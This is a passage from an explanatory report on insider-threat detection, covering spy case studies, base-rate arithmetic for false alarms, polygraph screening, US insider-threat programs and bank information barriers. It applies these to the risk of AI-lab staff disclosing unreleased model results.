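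| Stressors | Bereavement, debt, trouble at work; also happy events that demand adjustment | May be absent, or may be a crisis in a friend's life or another country |
| Concerning behaviour | Quarrels, lateness, security violations, unreported foreign travel | Absent unless the outside contact itself breaks a rule |
| Organisational response | Inattention, poor investigation, abrupt dismissal | Absent, because nobody has noticed a problem |

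Shaw and Sellers count any contact with a risky group before employment as a tie, including contact for professional reasons. Researchers at frontier labs often have friends and former teammates at competitors, so this criterion fits much of the staff and does little to distinguish one employee from another.

The evidence for the other steps is also weaker than it looks. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a conflict, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. The article gives no comparable figure for colleagues who did not. If nearly all of them had also had a poor review or a conflict at some point, such experiences would not help identify likely spies. Herbig's files record stress much less often, with debt trouble in 33% of cases and a conflict that seemed to trigger the spying in 8%. Some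 of that gap is due to missing information, since few news reports describe a spy's quarrels at work.

On prediction, Shaw and Sellers say that the science "remains in its infancy", and they recommend the path mainly for assessing people who have already come to the attention of security staff.

### Fuchs, Montes and Teixeira

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, joined the Communist Party before fleeing the Nazis in 1933. He settled in Britain, worked on the atomic bomb there and at Los Alamos, and passed secrets to the Soviet Union from 1941 until 1949. His loyalty was to communism, and although he once accepted £100 from a Soviet contact, nobody seriously thinks he spied for money. Colleagues trusted him, and he was fond of them. In his 1950 confession he described keeping his friendships and his spying in separate parts of his mind, which he called "controlled schizophrenia". In the critical-path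 model of insider risk, his politics were the clearest warning sign. British security officers had a report that he was a communist, but they cleared him more than once.

Ana Montes became the leading Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency while working for Cuban intelligence. She was an American of Puerto Rican descent, so a check of her nationality would have found no link to Cuba. At her sentencing in 2002 she said she had felt "morally obligated" to help Cuba defend itself against American policy. Herbig, drawing on an indictment, writes that Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984 through a friend at graduate school. The friend now lives in Sweden and has not stood trial. Shaw and Sellers suggest that Cuban intelligence may have recruited Montes earlier, while she was a student in Madrid.

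Shaw and Sellers find warning signs in her career. She had travelled a lot, alienated colleagues, and reportedly walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis. But many loyal analysts also travel and alienate colleagues, and these details gained much of their significance after the FBI arrested her in 2001, when she had been helping Cuba for well over a decade.

Jack Teixeira meant his leaks for a much smaller audience, the members of an online chat group. He was a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard when the FBI arrested him in April 2023 for posting classified documents there. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors pointed to his boasts about his access, while his lawyers said he wanted to educate his friends about world events and never meant to harm the United States. PERSEREC's data end before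 his case, but someone classifying his motives would have had to weigh recognition against ingratiation.

The critical-path model fits Teixeira's case better than Fuchs's. Teixeira's school had suspended him over remarks about weapons, his supervisors had told him to stop taking notes on classified material, and an Air Force investigation found that some of those supervisors had failed to report what they knew. Fuchs and Montes, who had stronger convictions, showed their employers fewer warning signs.

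### Who is missing from the data

PERSEREC and CERT can't count people who were never caught, and motive affects the chance of being caught. Unexplained wealth showed up in 21% of PERSEREC's cases, and a spy who takes no money avoids that clue. Loyalty may therefore be more common among undetected spies than among known ones. But investigators may also look harder at people with foreign connections, so loyalty based on some of those ties could be overrepresented among known spies.

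Companies keep many insider incidents to themselves. Hanley, Dean and colleagues (2011), in *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases*, cite a survey in which organisations handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. CERT's later figures also miss such incidents, because the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers only malicious insiders in publicly known cases that were neither dismissed by a court nor settled. Neither paper's cases would include an evaluator who told a friend about a test result and was quietly warned by her manager.

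The larger gap concerns people with the same ties who leaked nothing. Herbig's data show how many known spies acted from loyalty, whereas a lab needs to know how many people with outside loyalties go on to disclose secrets. The two can differ enormously. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than 0.001% of people with access to classified information ever commit treason, or one in 100,000. Suppose that 36% of those spies act from loyalty, and that all of them come from the tenth of the workforce with the strongest outside ties:

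1 in 100,000 × 0.36 ÷ 0.1 = 3.6 in 100,000

Even in that group, more than 99.99% of people would never spy. The calculation covers treason, which is far rarer and more serious than telling a friend about an unreleased model. The rate of casual disclosure at a lab could therefore be much higher, but nobody has published a figure for it.

Researchers can compare spies with a whole population when official records describe that population. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, for example, Nowrasteh (2021) analysed espionage as a risk of immigration. No comparable records exist of people's friendships or the causes they support, and country of birth is a poor guide to either. A study could instead follow employees over time and compare those who disclosed secrets with those who did not. Moore and colleagues warn that such studies will always be difficult because so few people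 go on to steal anything.

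## How do insider-threat programs work, and whom do they catch?

An insider-threat program has to find very few people among employees who mostly mean no harm. It works best on people who leave records or show obvious signs of trouble. Security staff can catch an engineer who copies files, and they may notice an employee with serious personal problems. They have far less evidence when a contented researcher tells a friend what a model can do.

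### The American model, step by step

In October 2011, the year after WikiLeaks published hundreds of thousands of secret US military and diplomatic documents, President Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (2011). Under the order, every federal agency with access to classified information must run a program to detect and prevent insider threats. A year later, the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) set 26 requirements for these programs, and the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how agencies can meet them. Companies with classified contracts must run similar programs, but other companies can choose whether to have one.

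Vetting and limits on access are older than the order and rest on separate rules about security clearances. Investigators examine an applicant's past before an agency grants a clearance, and the agency later repeats the check or monitors official records for signs such as arrests and debts. A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but they also need a work-related reason to see any particular one. These limits reduce the number of people who have something to disclose and, after a leak, the number investigators have to consider, but they don't catch anyone by themselves.

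Agencies log computer use at two levels of detail. Ordinary audit logs record events, such as who logged on and who opened, printed or exported a file. User activity monitoring can also record keystrokes, take screenshots, copy files and capture the full text of emails and chats. Agencies must install it on every device that stores or can access national security information, and some have extended it to unclassified networks. Employees sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring. The monitoring collects more than anyone could read, so analysts write triggers, which are rules that raise an alert for certain kinds of activity.

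The analysts then look at what the organisation already knows about the person. The task force's list of useful personnel records includes performance reviews, complaints about lateness, deductions from pay, mental health records and equal opportunity complaints. Security files cover foreign travel, foreign contacts and past violations. These records can clear people as well as incriminate them, for example by showing that someone who suddenly started logging on at night had moved to a different shift.

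Colleagues are another source of information. Within 30 days of hiring and every year after that, agencies must train everyone with a clearance to recognise and report warning signs. They must also provide a secure electronic channel for reports that only the insider-threat staff can read. The channel does not have to be anonymous.

All of this information goes to a central team, usually called a hub. The hub is meant to catch combinations of signs that separate offices would miss. A late-night download, a recent resignation and a colleague's concern may each look harmless to the office that knows about it, but suspicious to someone who sees all three. Large agencies feed the data into analytical software, while a small agency can meet the standard with a committee whose members bring paper files to a meeting.

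When an alert comes in, an analyst first checks that the data are right and looks for an innocent explanation. If the concern remains, the agency opens a preliminary inquiry. It must tell the FBI immediately about any sign that someone has given classified information to a foreign power. It can refer less serious matters to human resources or an employee assistance office. Lawyers and whistleblower-protection officials advise throughout, because employees may lawfully report wrongdoing to certain people and the program must not punish them for it.

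### Where vetting falls short

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by the nuclear-security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014), collects security failures from nuclear plants, armies, banks, intelligence agencies and bodyguard units. It warns managers not to assume that background checks solve the insider problem, because many insiders were trustworthy when they were checked and turned to crime only later. Leonid Smirnov, for example, had worked at a Russian nuclear site for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. An outside loyalty can also develop after someone is hired, for example through a new friendship, and a background check done before hiring cannot reveal it.

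*An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), written for PERSEREC, examines whether the Defense Department should give psychological tests to more applicants, perhaps all of them. It draws on published research and interviews with nine specialists. Baweja and colleagues found good evidence that traits such as narcissism are related to insider attacks, but they called large-scale testing premature because it is expensive, applicants have every reason to give flattering answers, and most studies look back at people who have already attacked. They recommended starting with the most sensitive jobs and testing again when a concern arises. The tests are meant to identify people who are manipulative, angry or unwell, so they may miss a contented employee with divided loyalties.

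### Four real alarms and a hundred false ones

Any method of picking out suspects misses some guilty people and flags some innocent ones, who are called false positives. When guilty people are rare, even a method with a low false-positive rate can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones.

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 intend to disclose a secret. The base rate is therefore 1 in 1,000. The lab uses a screen, which might be a set of software triggers or a points system for warning signs, that catches 80% of the people who intend to disclose and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

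5 × 80% = 4 real alarms

4,995 × 2% ≈ 100 false alarms

4 ÷ 104 ≈ 4% of alarms are right

That is a very good screen by the standards of the field, yet 96% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Now suppose that the five are loyal to their employer as well as to someone else and show few of the usual signs, so that the screen catches only 20% of them:

5 × 20% = 1 real alarm

1 ÷ 101 ≈ 1% of alarms are right

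The lab still gets about 100 false alarms, because these come from innocent staff, whose behaviour hasn't changed. It does the same amount of investigating for a quarter of the benefit, and four of the five go unnoticed.

For half of its alarms to be right, the lab could have at most 4 false positives among 4,995 people (0.08%) in the better case and one (0.02%) in the worse case. The assumed base rate may also be too high. A workforce of 5,000 would contain an average of 0.05 spies at the rate of treason that Taylor and Snow estimated, though casual disclosure is probably more common than treason.

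A false alarm need not ruin anyone's life, because triage would probably show that most of the hundred had changed shifts or were working on a large project. A second check can also help a lot. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about three of the four real suspects would remain, along with two innocent people. But it has to use different evidence, since an interview prompted by the same odd working hours would probably repeat the first mistake. For the loyal insiders, a second check with the same 20% success rate would leave a one-in-five chance of finding anyone.

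Frequent false alarms can also make the people who answer them less vigilant. In 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, reached the wall of a building in Tennessee that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. According to Bunn and Sagan, they had set off several detectors on the way. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently grown tired of going to look. The activists were outsiders, but an analyst who has cleared 99 employees in a row may well fail to investigate the hundredth alert properly.

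### What the polygraph review found

The most careful published version of this calculation is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which assessed the science behind polygraph tests. These tests measure bodily responses, such as heart rate, while the subject answers questions. The US Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, used them to screen employees for espionage. The council's committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, which is the same base rate as in the lab above. It assumed the test was more accurate than the research supported, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

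An examiner can set the test to flag more or fewer people, and neither setting gives a good result. This table shows the committee's two settings alongside the two versions of the lab.

| Screen | Guilty people caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, usual warning signs present | 4 of 5 | about 100 of 4,995 | 4% |
| Lab, few warning signs | 1 of 5 | about 100 of 4,995 | 1% |
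| Polygraph, suspicious setting | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, lenient setting | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |

The suspicious setting flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. The lenient setting clears almost everyone, including eight of the ten spies. The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

The committee did find that polygraphs detect lies at rates well above chance when the questions concern a specific event, such as whether someone took a certain file home yesterday. Screening questions have to be vaguer. One of the committee's examples is whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Employees may not know the honest answer, and someone who doesn't think of dinner conversation as disclosure could say no and believe it.

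The committee also thought that polygraphs might deter some people and persuade others to confess, as long as those people believed the test worked. This benefit does not depend on the test's accuracy, and any visible monitoring could provide it. But managers may also come to trust the test and relax their other precautions, which is dangerous because spies can pass it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests.

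The Energy Department later narrowed its polygraph program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, and if the remaining jobs are the ones that spies want, a flagged employee is also more likely to be a spy. Most AI labs could not copy even the smaller program, because a 1988 federal law bars most private U.S. employers from using lie detectors to screen staff.

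### What auditors can and can't tell

Plenty of evidence shows that insider-threat programs exist. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that all six parts of the Defense Department it examined had begun to set up programs in line with the standards. It asked the department for better guidance on assessing risk and for an office to oversee the whole effort.

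Progress elsewhere was slow. The Energy Department set up its program in 2014, but in 2023 GAO found that it still had not put seven required measures in place. By then, independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, according to Defense One (2023). Among other things, GAO recommended that the department track and report how it responds to such reviews.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) comes closer to measuring how a program performs. The Defense Department's hubs must report serious incidents to a central analysis centre, so that someone can see patterns across the department. The auditors found 200 incidents that met the conditions for a report, but the hubs had not reported 85 of them (43%). Some reports arrived within a day, and others took more than two years. The hubs already knew about all 200 incidents,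 so better detection would not have helped.

None of these audits measured whether the programs reduce harm. The number of the 26 standards an agency meets doesn't show how many leaks it has stopped or how many people it has deterred. Nobody can count the people a program has deterred, and the number it catches is hard to interpret. If an agency catches one leaker one year and three the next, it may have become better at detection or it may have more leakers.

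A convincing study would compare similar agencies that adopted the same measure at different times, or plant harmless test cases and count how many the staff notice. No such study of a whole program seems to have been published. Planted tests are also informative only if the staff aren't warned about them. Bunn and Sagan describe how the contractor that guarded the uranium site in Tennessee earned top marks and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. An inspector general found in 2004 that its managers had been telling the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target.

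Jack Teixeira posted classified documents online more than ten years after Obama signed the order, and supervisors who had seen warning signs failed to report them. His case shows that formal rules can be in force for a decade without getting people to make the reports the rules depend on, though a single failure doesn't prove that the programs are useless.

### Software tested on an imaginary company

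Researchers who build detection software rarely get data from real companies, because the logs contain private messages and real insiders are scarce. Most of these researchers use synthetic data from Carnegie Mellon's CERT program. The data imitate the logons, emails, file access, web browsing and device use of an invented organisation with a few malicious employees.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes software that looks for several kinds of evidence that support each other before it raises an alarm. On release 4.2 of the CERT data, this cut false alarms from about 80 a day, under a simpler set of rules, to 6.3. Another method also tested in the paper produced only 0.4 false alarms a day but found almost none of the insiders.

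They scored the systems with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a system finds most of the insiders and most of its alarms are right. The quiet method scored 0.03 at identifying insiders, and the new one scored about 22 times as much, or nearly 0.7. If the new method's two rates were equal, it would find roughly two in three insiders, and roughly two in three of its alarms would be right.

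That is a real improvement, but it would look much weaker in a lab. Release 4.2 contains 1,000 employees, 70 of whom are malicious, so insiders make up 7% of the staff instead of 0.1%. The screen from the earlier example, which catches 80% and wrongly flags 2%, would do very well there:

70 × 80% = 56 real alarms

930 × 2% ≈ 19 false alarms

56 ÷ 75 ≈ 75% of alarms are right

The screen's alarms are correct 4% of the time in the lab and 75% of the time on the benchmark, only because the benchmark has more insiders. The number of alarms would also grow with the workforce. If 1,000 employees produce 6.3 false alarms a day, 5,000 would produce about 32, or some 8,000 in a working year, although many might concern the same people.

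The content of the data is another problem. CERT's data are synthetic, although *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* treats them as coming from a real enterprise. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which offers a replacement, notes that they contain no workplace chat threads, project tickets or descriptions of code changes. Staff at an AI lab do much of their writing in these forms. For *Chimera* (2025), another simulator, experts rated the realism of several datasets. They found the daily rhythm of activity in CERT's simulated office believable but the text in its logs largely meaningless. Software trained on such data can learn when people send messages and how many, but little about what a dangerous message says. A rival dataset came from real people, but they were taking part in a competition and were active around the clock.

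The malicious insiders in the CERT dataset are also the wrong kind for this question. In release 4.2, they leak files, take data to a competitor or sabotage a system out of resentment, and all of them do something on a computer that they had not done before. The release has no example of an employee who is happy at work and tells a friend about a test result over lunch.

Language models may help with the problem of meaning, since they can judge what a message is about. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) tested how well models could find signs of an insider threat in system log messages written by Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1% of which contained them. Sonnet 3.7 beat GPT-4o on nearly every measure and raised fewer false alarms. But Sonnet had also written the messages, so it may have been recognising its own idea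 of what an insider looks like. Both models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do better on the same task, but that wouldn't show how well they perform on a real company's messages, where nobody has labelled the threats.

There appear to be no published field trials that report how many insiders insider-threat software caught in a working organisation and how many innocent people it flagged. Companies that sell or use these systems may have such figures but have little reason to release them. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research at PERSEREC and elsewhere, argues for studying human behaviour instead of relying on technology alone. When a secret is passed on by word of mouth, the behaviour of the people nearby is the most relevant.

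### Why colleagues say nothing

Colleagues sometimes catch spies. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, was passing secrets to Israel in the 1980s. His supervisor had caught him in a lie and noticed how many top-secret documents he was requesting, but thought he was only a bad employee. Then a coworker reported seeing him leave the building late on a Friday with a package of classified material and get into a car with his wife. Investigators soon confirmed that he was regularly removing secrets.

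*Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) contrasts this with the case of Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman in a Soviet spy ring. His colleagues knew that he took classified papers home and had seen some in his locker. They assumed he was keeping up with his work, and none of them reported him before his arrest. Both cases involved a visible physical object, but someone had to be suspicious to recognize it as a threat.

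For their PERSEREC study, Wood and Marshall-Mies spoke to security and management staff from 20 government agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. People said they would report a real threat to national security, but they rarely reported anything else. They couldn't see how a colleague's drinking or debts led to espionage, the rules didn't make clear what they had to report, and they feared that reporting would hurt the colleague or themselves. "You don't want to play God," said one supervisor. Managers also described loyalty within teams that train together and stick together.

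Loyalty to colleagues makes people less likely to report a coworker with divided loyalties. This matters in a research team, where people are often friends and it is normal to discuss work with outsiders. Before reporting a teammate who said too much to someone from another lab, a researcher has to decide that the disclosure was serious, that it was not authorised, and that it is worth getting a friend into trouble.

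A later study, *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), measured how often required reports to the Defense Department's personnel security system were missing. It took reportable events from the department's own databases and looked for a matching security report for each. The share with no matching report ranged from 65% to 99%, depending on the kind of event and how strictly the study matched the records. It was 91% to 98% for positive drug tests and 66% to 73% for criminal investigations.

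These figures do not directly measure how often coworkers keep quiet. A laboratory had recorded each positive drug test, so at least one official knew, and the problem may have been a paperwork failure. Still, if organisations fail to pass on information as unambiguous as test results and arrests, they are unlikely to do better with an awkward remark at a conference.

Wood and Marshall-Mies proposed a short list of behaviours that staff must report, with examples, and confidentiality for those who ask for it. *Personnel Security*, a resource page from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, now includes such a list, limited to serious behaviour that staff can recognise with little or no guesswork. Specialists interviewed for another study by PERSEREC (2019) recommended training based on realistic scenarios and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some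 also wanted to hold people accountable for failing to report. A clear list should help when a colleague takes classified papers home, but it will help less with a conversation between friends, because judging whether a remark gave anything away usually takes guesswork.

### When people report and nothing happens

Reports of worrying behavior help only if someone acts on them. Before the US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, he had spent years telling colleagues and superiors that he thought suicide bombing was justified. Bunn and Sagan give several reasons why nobody stopped him. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. His formal reviews were all positive, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base.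 Two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed the other was following his emails with a foreign extremist.

Hubs are meant to prevent this kind of confusion. The Hasan case is a good argument for having one, but it happened before the 2011 order, so it isn't evidence that hubs work. Hasan was also an unusually visible threat. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand, but most of them had a grievance, and people with grievances tend to show it.

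Managers can also be too fond of their staff to see the risk they pose. Bunn and Sagan warn that organisations with carefully selected elite staff tend to assume that insider threats happen elsewhere, and that people assume colleagues they like are trustworthy. The Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi kept her Sikh bodyguards after ordering an attack on Sikh separatists in Sikhism's holiest temple, because removing them would have contradicted her secular politics. Two of them, including her favourite, killed her in October 1984. The case shows the danger of relying on affection but is a poor argument for judging people by their group. Nearly all Sikhs in Indian government service remained loyal, and a rule excluding them would have had the same base-rate problem as any other screen.

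Bruce Ivins's case is the closest in the collection to one of loyalty to a cause. In autumn 2001 someone posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory who had helped develop an anthrax vaccine. He died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and his lawyer maintained that he was innocent. A scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

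Bunn and Sagan accept the FBI's conclusion as the best available. By that account, Ivins wanted to revive national interest in the danger of anthrax and probably did not mean to kill anyone. He may have thought frightening the country would serve it. He also stood to gain money, professional standing and the admiration of a woman at work. Bunn and Sagan conclude that screening people for loyalty and looking for ties to terrorists aren't enough, because neither would identify someone who does serious harm for what he considers a good reason.

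The Ivins case is too extreme to support many conclusions about ordinary disclosure. Bunn and Sagan describe Ivins as a sick man with warped judgement, and a program that looked for personal troubles would have had something to find. A virologist who warns two university colleagues about an unreleased AI model may be well, and may even be right about the danger. In both cases, an employee decides alone what the public interest requires.

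### Which parts could notice a conversation?

An AI lab that adopted the American insider-threat standards in full would be well placed to notice someone copying a file, but much less able to notice an evaluator telling a friend the result of a test.

| Component | Someone copies a large file | Someone tells a friend a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Rarely predicts it | Rarely predicts it |
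| Access limits | Fewer people can copy it | Fewer people know it |
| Activity logging | Can record the copying itself | Shows who opened the result, and any chat on a monitored device |
| Behavioural indicators | May show a grievance or a planned departure | Probably nothing |
| Colleagues | May see something odd | May overhear, or hear of it later from the friend |
| Central team | Can connect the copying with other signs | Can work backwards once the result turns up outside |
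| Response | May stop the transfer in time | Cannot make the friend forget |

Monitoring can capture a conversation only if it takes place on a device or network that the employer controls, so it would miss one held on a walk in the park. The logs are more useful after a leak. If a finding appears in the press and 60 people had opened the memo or attended the meeting, one of them is probably the source, and finding one person among 60 is much easier than finding 5 among 5,000. The screen that catches 80% and wrongly flags 2% would now flag about one innocent person and have a good chance of flagging the source. If the source shows few signs and the chance of catching them is only 20%, investigators will probably have to rely on questions about the specific event, which is also where the polygraph did best. Limiting access helps too, because without limits the list might include 600 people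 instead of 60.

This works only when a leak becomes visible. The article about Astra gave OpenAI a reason to investigate, but a private tip to a friend, an investor or a former teammate usually gives an employer no such reason. The lab then depends on someone who took part in the conversation or heard it to report it. The friend has no duty to the lab and may not know that the information was secret. Colleagues may be present at a conference or a party, but they have all the reasons to stay silent that Wood and Marshall-Mies recorded.

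The employee who spoke is the only insider certain to have been there, and she may report it herself. Security managers in the PERSEREC study said they received self-reports most often, followed by a few reports from supervisors and fewer still from coworkers. An evaluator with no wish to harm her lab might well admit the next morning that she had said too much, if she realised it and expected a fair hearing. The lab could then ask the friend to keep quiet, or bring forward a safeguard or an announcement. If she expects to lose her job, she will probably say nothing, and the rest of the program is unlikely to detect what happened.

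## How does a bank's information barrier work?

Under a bank's information barrier, compliance staff record who knows each secret, limit what those people can do with it, and check whether anyone has made money from it. These controls apply to everyone who officially learns a secret, including contented employees, whom an insider-threat program would miss because it looks for people who behave oddly.

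The secrets behind a bank's information barrier are mostly material non-public information, meaning undisclosed information that a reasonable investor would consider important. A planned takeover is the usual example. The buyer normally offers more than the market price, so anyone who buys the target's shares beforehand can expect a profit.

### One merger, from first call to announcement

Suppose a company called Alder asks a bank to advise it on a secret offer to buy Birch, a publicly traded rival.

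The bankers who take the call notify the control room, the compliance unit that records who holds confidential information and restricts trading accordingly. They shouldn't wait for Alder to sign a contract, because nobody would be watching the bank's trades in the meantime. The law firm Proskauer reports that American examiners found this kind of delay a problem. *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020), an outline for an industry panel, lists earlier triggers for notifying the control room, such as a client's request for a specific proposal. The bank then names the deal team and starts a list of everyone who knows about the deal.

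If the control room judges the information material, it puts Birch on a watch list that few people can see. Traders go on dealing in Birch while compliance staff quietly check their trades. A separate restricted list, which staff can see, names the securities they may not trade or recommend. Adding Birch to that list at this stage would alert the whole bank that something was happening, so the control room normally waits until the deal is public or nearly so.

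The deal team works on the bank's "private side", while traders, salespeople and most research analysts work on its "public side". Key-card access keeps the two sides physically apart, and only approved team members can open the deal's files. Some banks also block remote log-ins and copying to removable storage. But the examiners found some private-side offices with glass walls that let passers-by see confidential information.

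After a few weeks the team needs advice from an analyst on the public side who knows Birch's industry. Bringing her inside the barrier is called a wall-crossing. Compliance staff approve it first, and a supervisor may then contact her so that the bankers don't do so directly. CertFuel's *Information Barriers and Watch / Restricted Lists*, a study guide for securities exams, describes the resulting record: the name of the deal, the analyst's written acknowledgement, a log entry and a restriction on her trading.

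Investors outside the bank can cross the wall too. If Alder plans to sell new shares to pay for Birch, the bank may ask a few large investors in confidence whether they would buy some. The bank first asks whether they are willing to receive inside information, because they can't trade on it once they have it.

Meanwhile, compliance staff watch communications and trades. Barrack and colleagues quote the examiners' finding that most firms read random samples of emails, while some look for large attachments sent to generic email domains. After the announcement, compliance staff can look back at who bought Birch shares. Proskauer says the patterns they look for include accounts that had never traded Birch before, newly opened accounts, and accounts with an unusually large part of their money in Birch. Because share purchases leave a record, this check can expose a tip even if nobody overheard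 the conversation in the restaurant, provided that the recipient traded and someone checks the right account.

Once Alder announces its offer, the analyst's knowledge of the offer is no longer inside information. The bank may still know things that the public does not, such as how much more Alder would pay if Birch refused. Proskauer notes that some firms stopped monitoring a company once its deal was public, even though they were still working on the deal.

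### Who sits above the barrier?

Some people, whom banks describe as "above the wall", have to see both sides. If Alder wants to borrow the purchase price, a committee must decide whether the bank can afford the loan. Risk staff then need to see both sides to add that loan to any Alder shares and bonds that the bank's traders already hold. Lawyers and compliance staff need access to enforce the rules, and the chief executive is responsible for both businesses.

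There can be a lot of them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms and markets. The FCA's *Market Watch 60* (2019), a newsletter on market conduct, describes one deal with 12 people on the team and more than 600 compliance, risk and other support staff with full access:

600 ÷ (600 + 12) ≈ 98%

At least 98% of the people who could read the inside information were not on the deal team. The FCA also found firms that classed some staff as "permanent insiders", who had routine access to all inside information for no obvious reason. It published these findings after a court convicted a former compliance officer at an investment bank of passing on details of several deals. She was on the insider lists, but her work did not require her to see the information.

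Support staff can often do their jobs with less access to confidential information. Some firms let IT staff maintain code-named folders without opening the files inside. It is harder to limit what a chief executive sees. Day describes Sidoti, an American research and brokerage firm whose founder and chief executive also managed a hedge fund. Over six months in 2014 and 2015, the fund made 126 trades in shares on Sidoti's restricted list, which Sidoti's employees could not trade for themselves.

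### What the law requires, and what the bank gains

In the United States, the main legal basis for information barriers is Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1988. It requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves) to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of material non-public information (official text on govinfo). What counts as reasonable depends on the firm's business.

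The European Union has more specific rules on records. Article 18 of its Market Abuse Regulation requires companies with traded securities, and anyone acting for them, to list every person who has access to inside information. From July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1291* (2026) extended to all of these lists a simpler template that had previously covered only some smaller companies. Each secret has its own section, which gives each person's role, the reason for their access, and when it began and ended, to the minute. People who can see all the inside information at all times may go in a separate section. In our example, Alder's list needs to name only one contact at the bank, because the bank keeps its own list of everyone there who knows. The UK has kept its own rules and has not changed them to match, according to the law firm Arthur Cox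 (2026).

Investigators can compare the names on these lists with those of people who traded at a suspicious time, but the lists don't stop anyone from talking.

A barrier also protects the bank itself. The law can treat a bank as a single person, so if its merger team knows about Alder's plan and its traders buy Birch shares, the bank may appear to have traded on inside information even if the traders knew nothing. A barrier helps the bank meet both requirements of a defence in a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule: the bank must show that the individual who made the trading decision was unaware of the information, and that it had reasonable policies to prevent misuse (GPO, 2012).

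A barrier also resolves conflicts between the bank's legal duties to different clients. Suppose the bank advises Alder and also acts for an investor who owns Birch shares. It may have a duty to tell the investor what it knows and a duty to Alder to keep that information confidential. Tuch explains in *Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls* that a barrier lets the bank meet both duties in law, and that barriers keep this legal effect despite evidence that they fail in important settings.

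A bank would therefore have a reason to build a barrier even if it leaked. In principle the SEC defence fails when the trader knew the secret, but Tuch points out that this is hard to prove. Information rarely leaves a trace, the only witnesses may have taken part, and the trader can attribute a well-timed trade to luck or skill. Clients want their own secrets kept, but some of the harm from a leak falls on other investors, who have no influence over the bank.

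Regulators punish weak barriers. Barrack and colleagues describe five American cases between 2009 and 2018, with penalties from $1.25 million to $22 million. Such penalties give firms more reason to have thorough procedures and good records, which examiners can check, than to prevent leaks that examiners are unlikely to find.

### Controls on personal ties

Banks use separate tools for employees whose outside interests could conflict with their duties. The table shows the usual form of these tools, though details vary between firms and countries.

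| Tool | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of outside interests | The employee reports second jobs, directorships, investments and gifts, and sometimes relatives' jobs | Most friendships, and loyalty to a cause |
| Pre-approval of personal trades | The employee asks compliance staff before buying or selling, and may have to hold the investment for a minimum period | Trades by a friend |
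| Recusal | The employee stays out of a deal that involves a declared tie | Any tie that nobody declared |
| Paid notice period, or garden leave | A departing employee stays at home on full pay before joining a rival | Secrets that outlast the notice period, and conversations during it |

Declarations and recusal don't treat the employee as a suspect. A banker whose sister is a director of Birch can report it, work on something else and keep everyone's trust. Garden leave also requires no judgement about motive. If a banker spends three months at home before starting a new job and Alder announces its offer in the second month, the offer is no longer a secret he can give his new employer, though he still has everything he has learned about how to run a takeover.

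Pre-approval of trades is the easiest to check, because compliance staff can compare an employee's requests with records from the broker. It can also reveal confidential information, since an employee who is refused permission to buy Birch shares may guess why.

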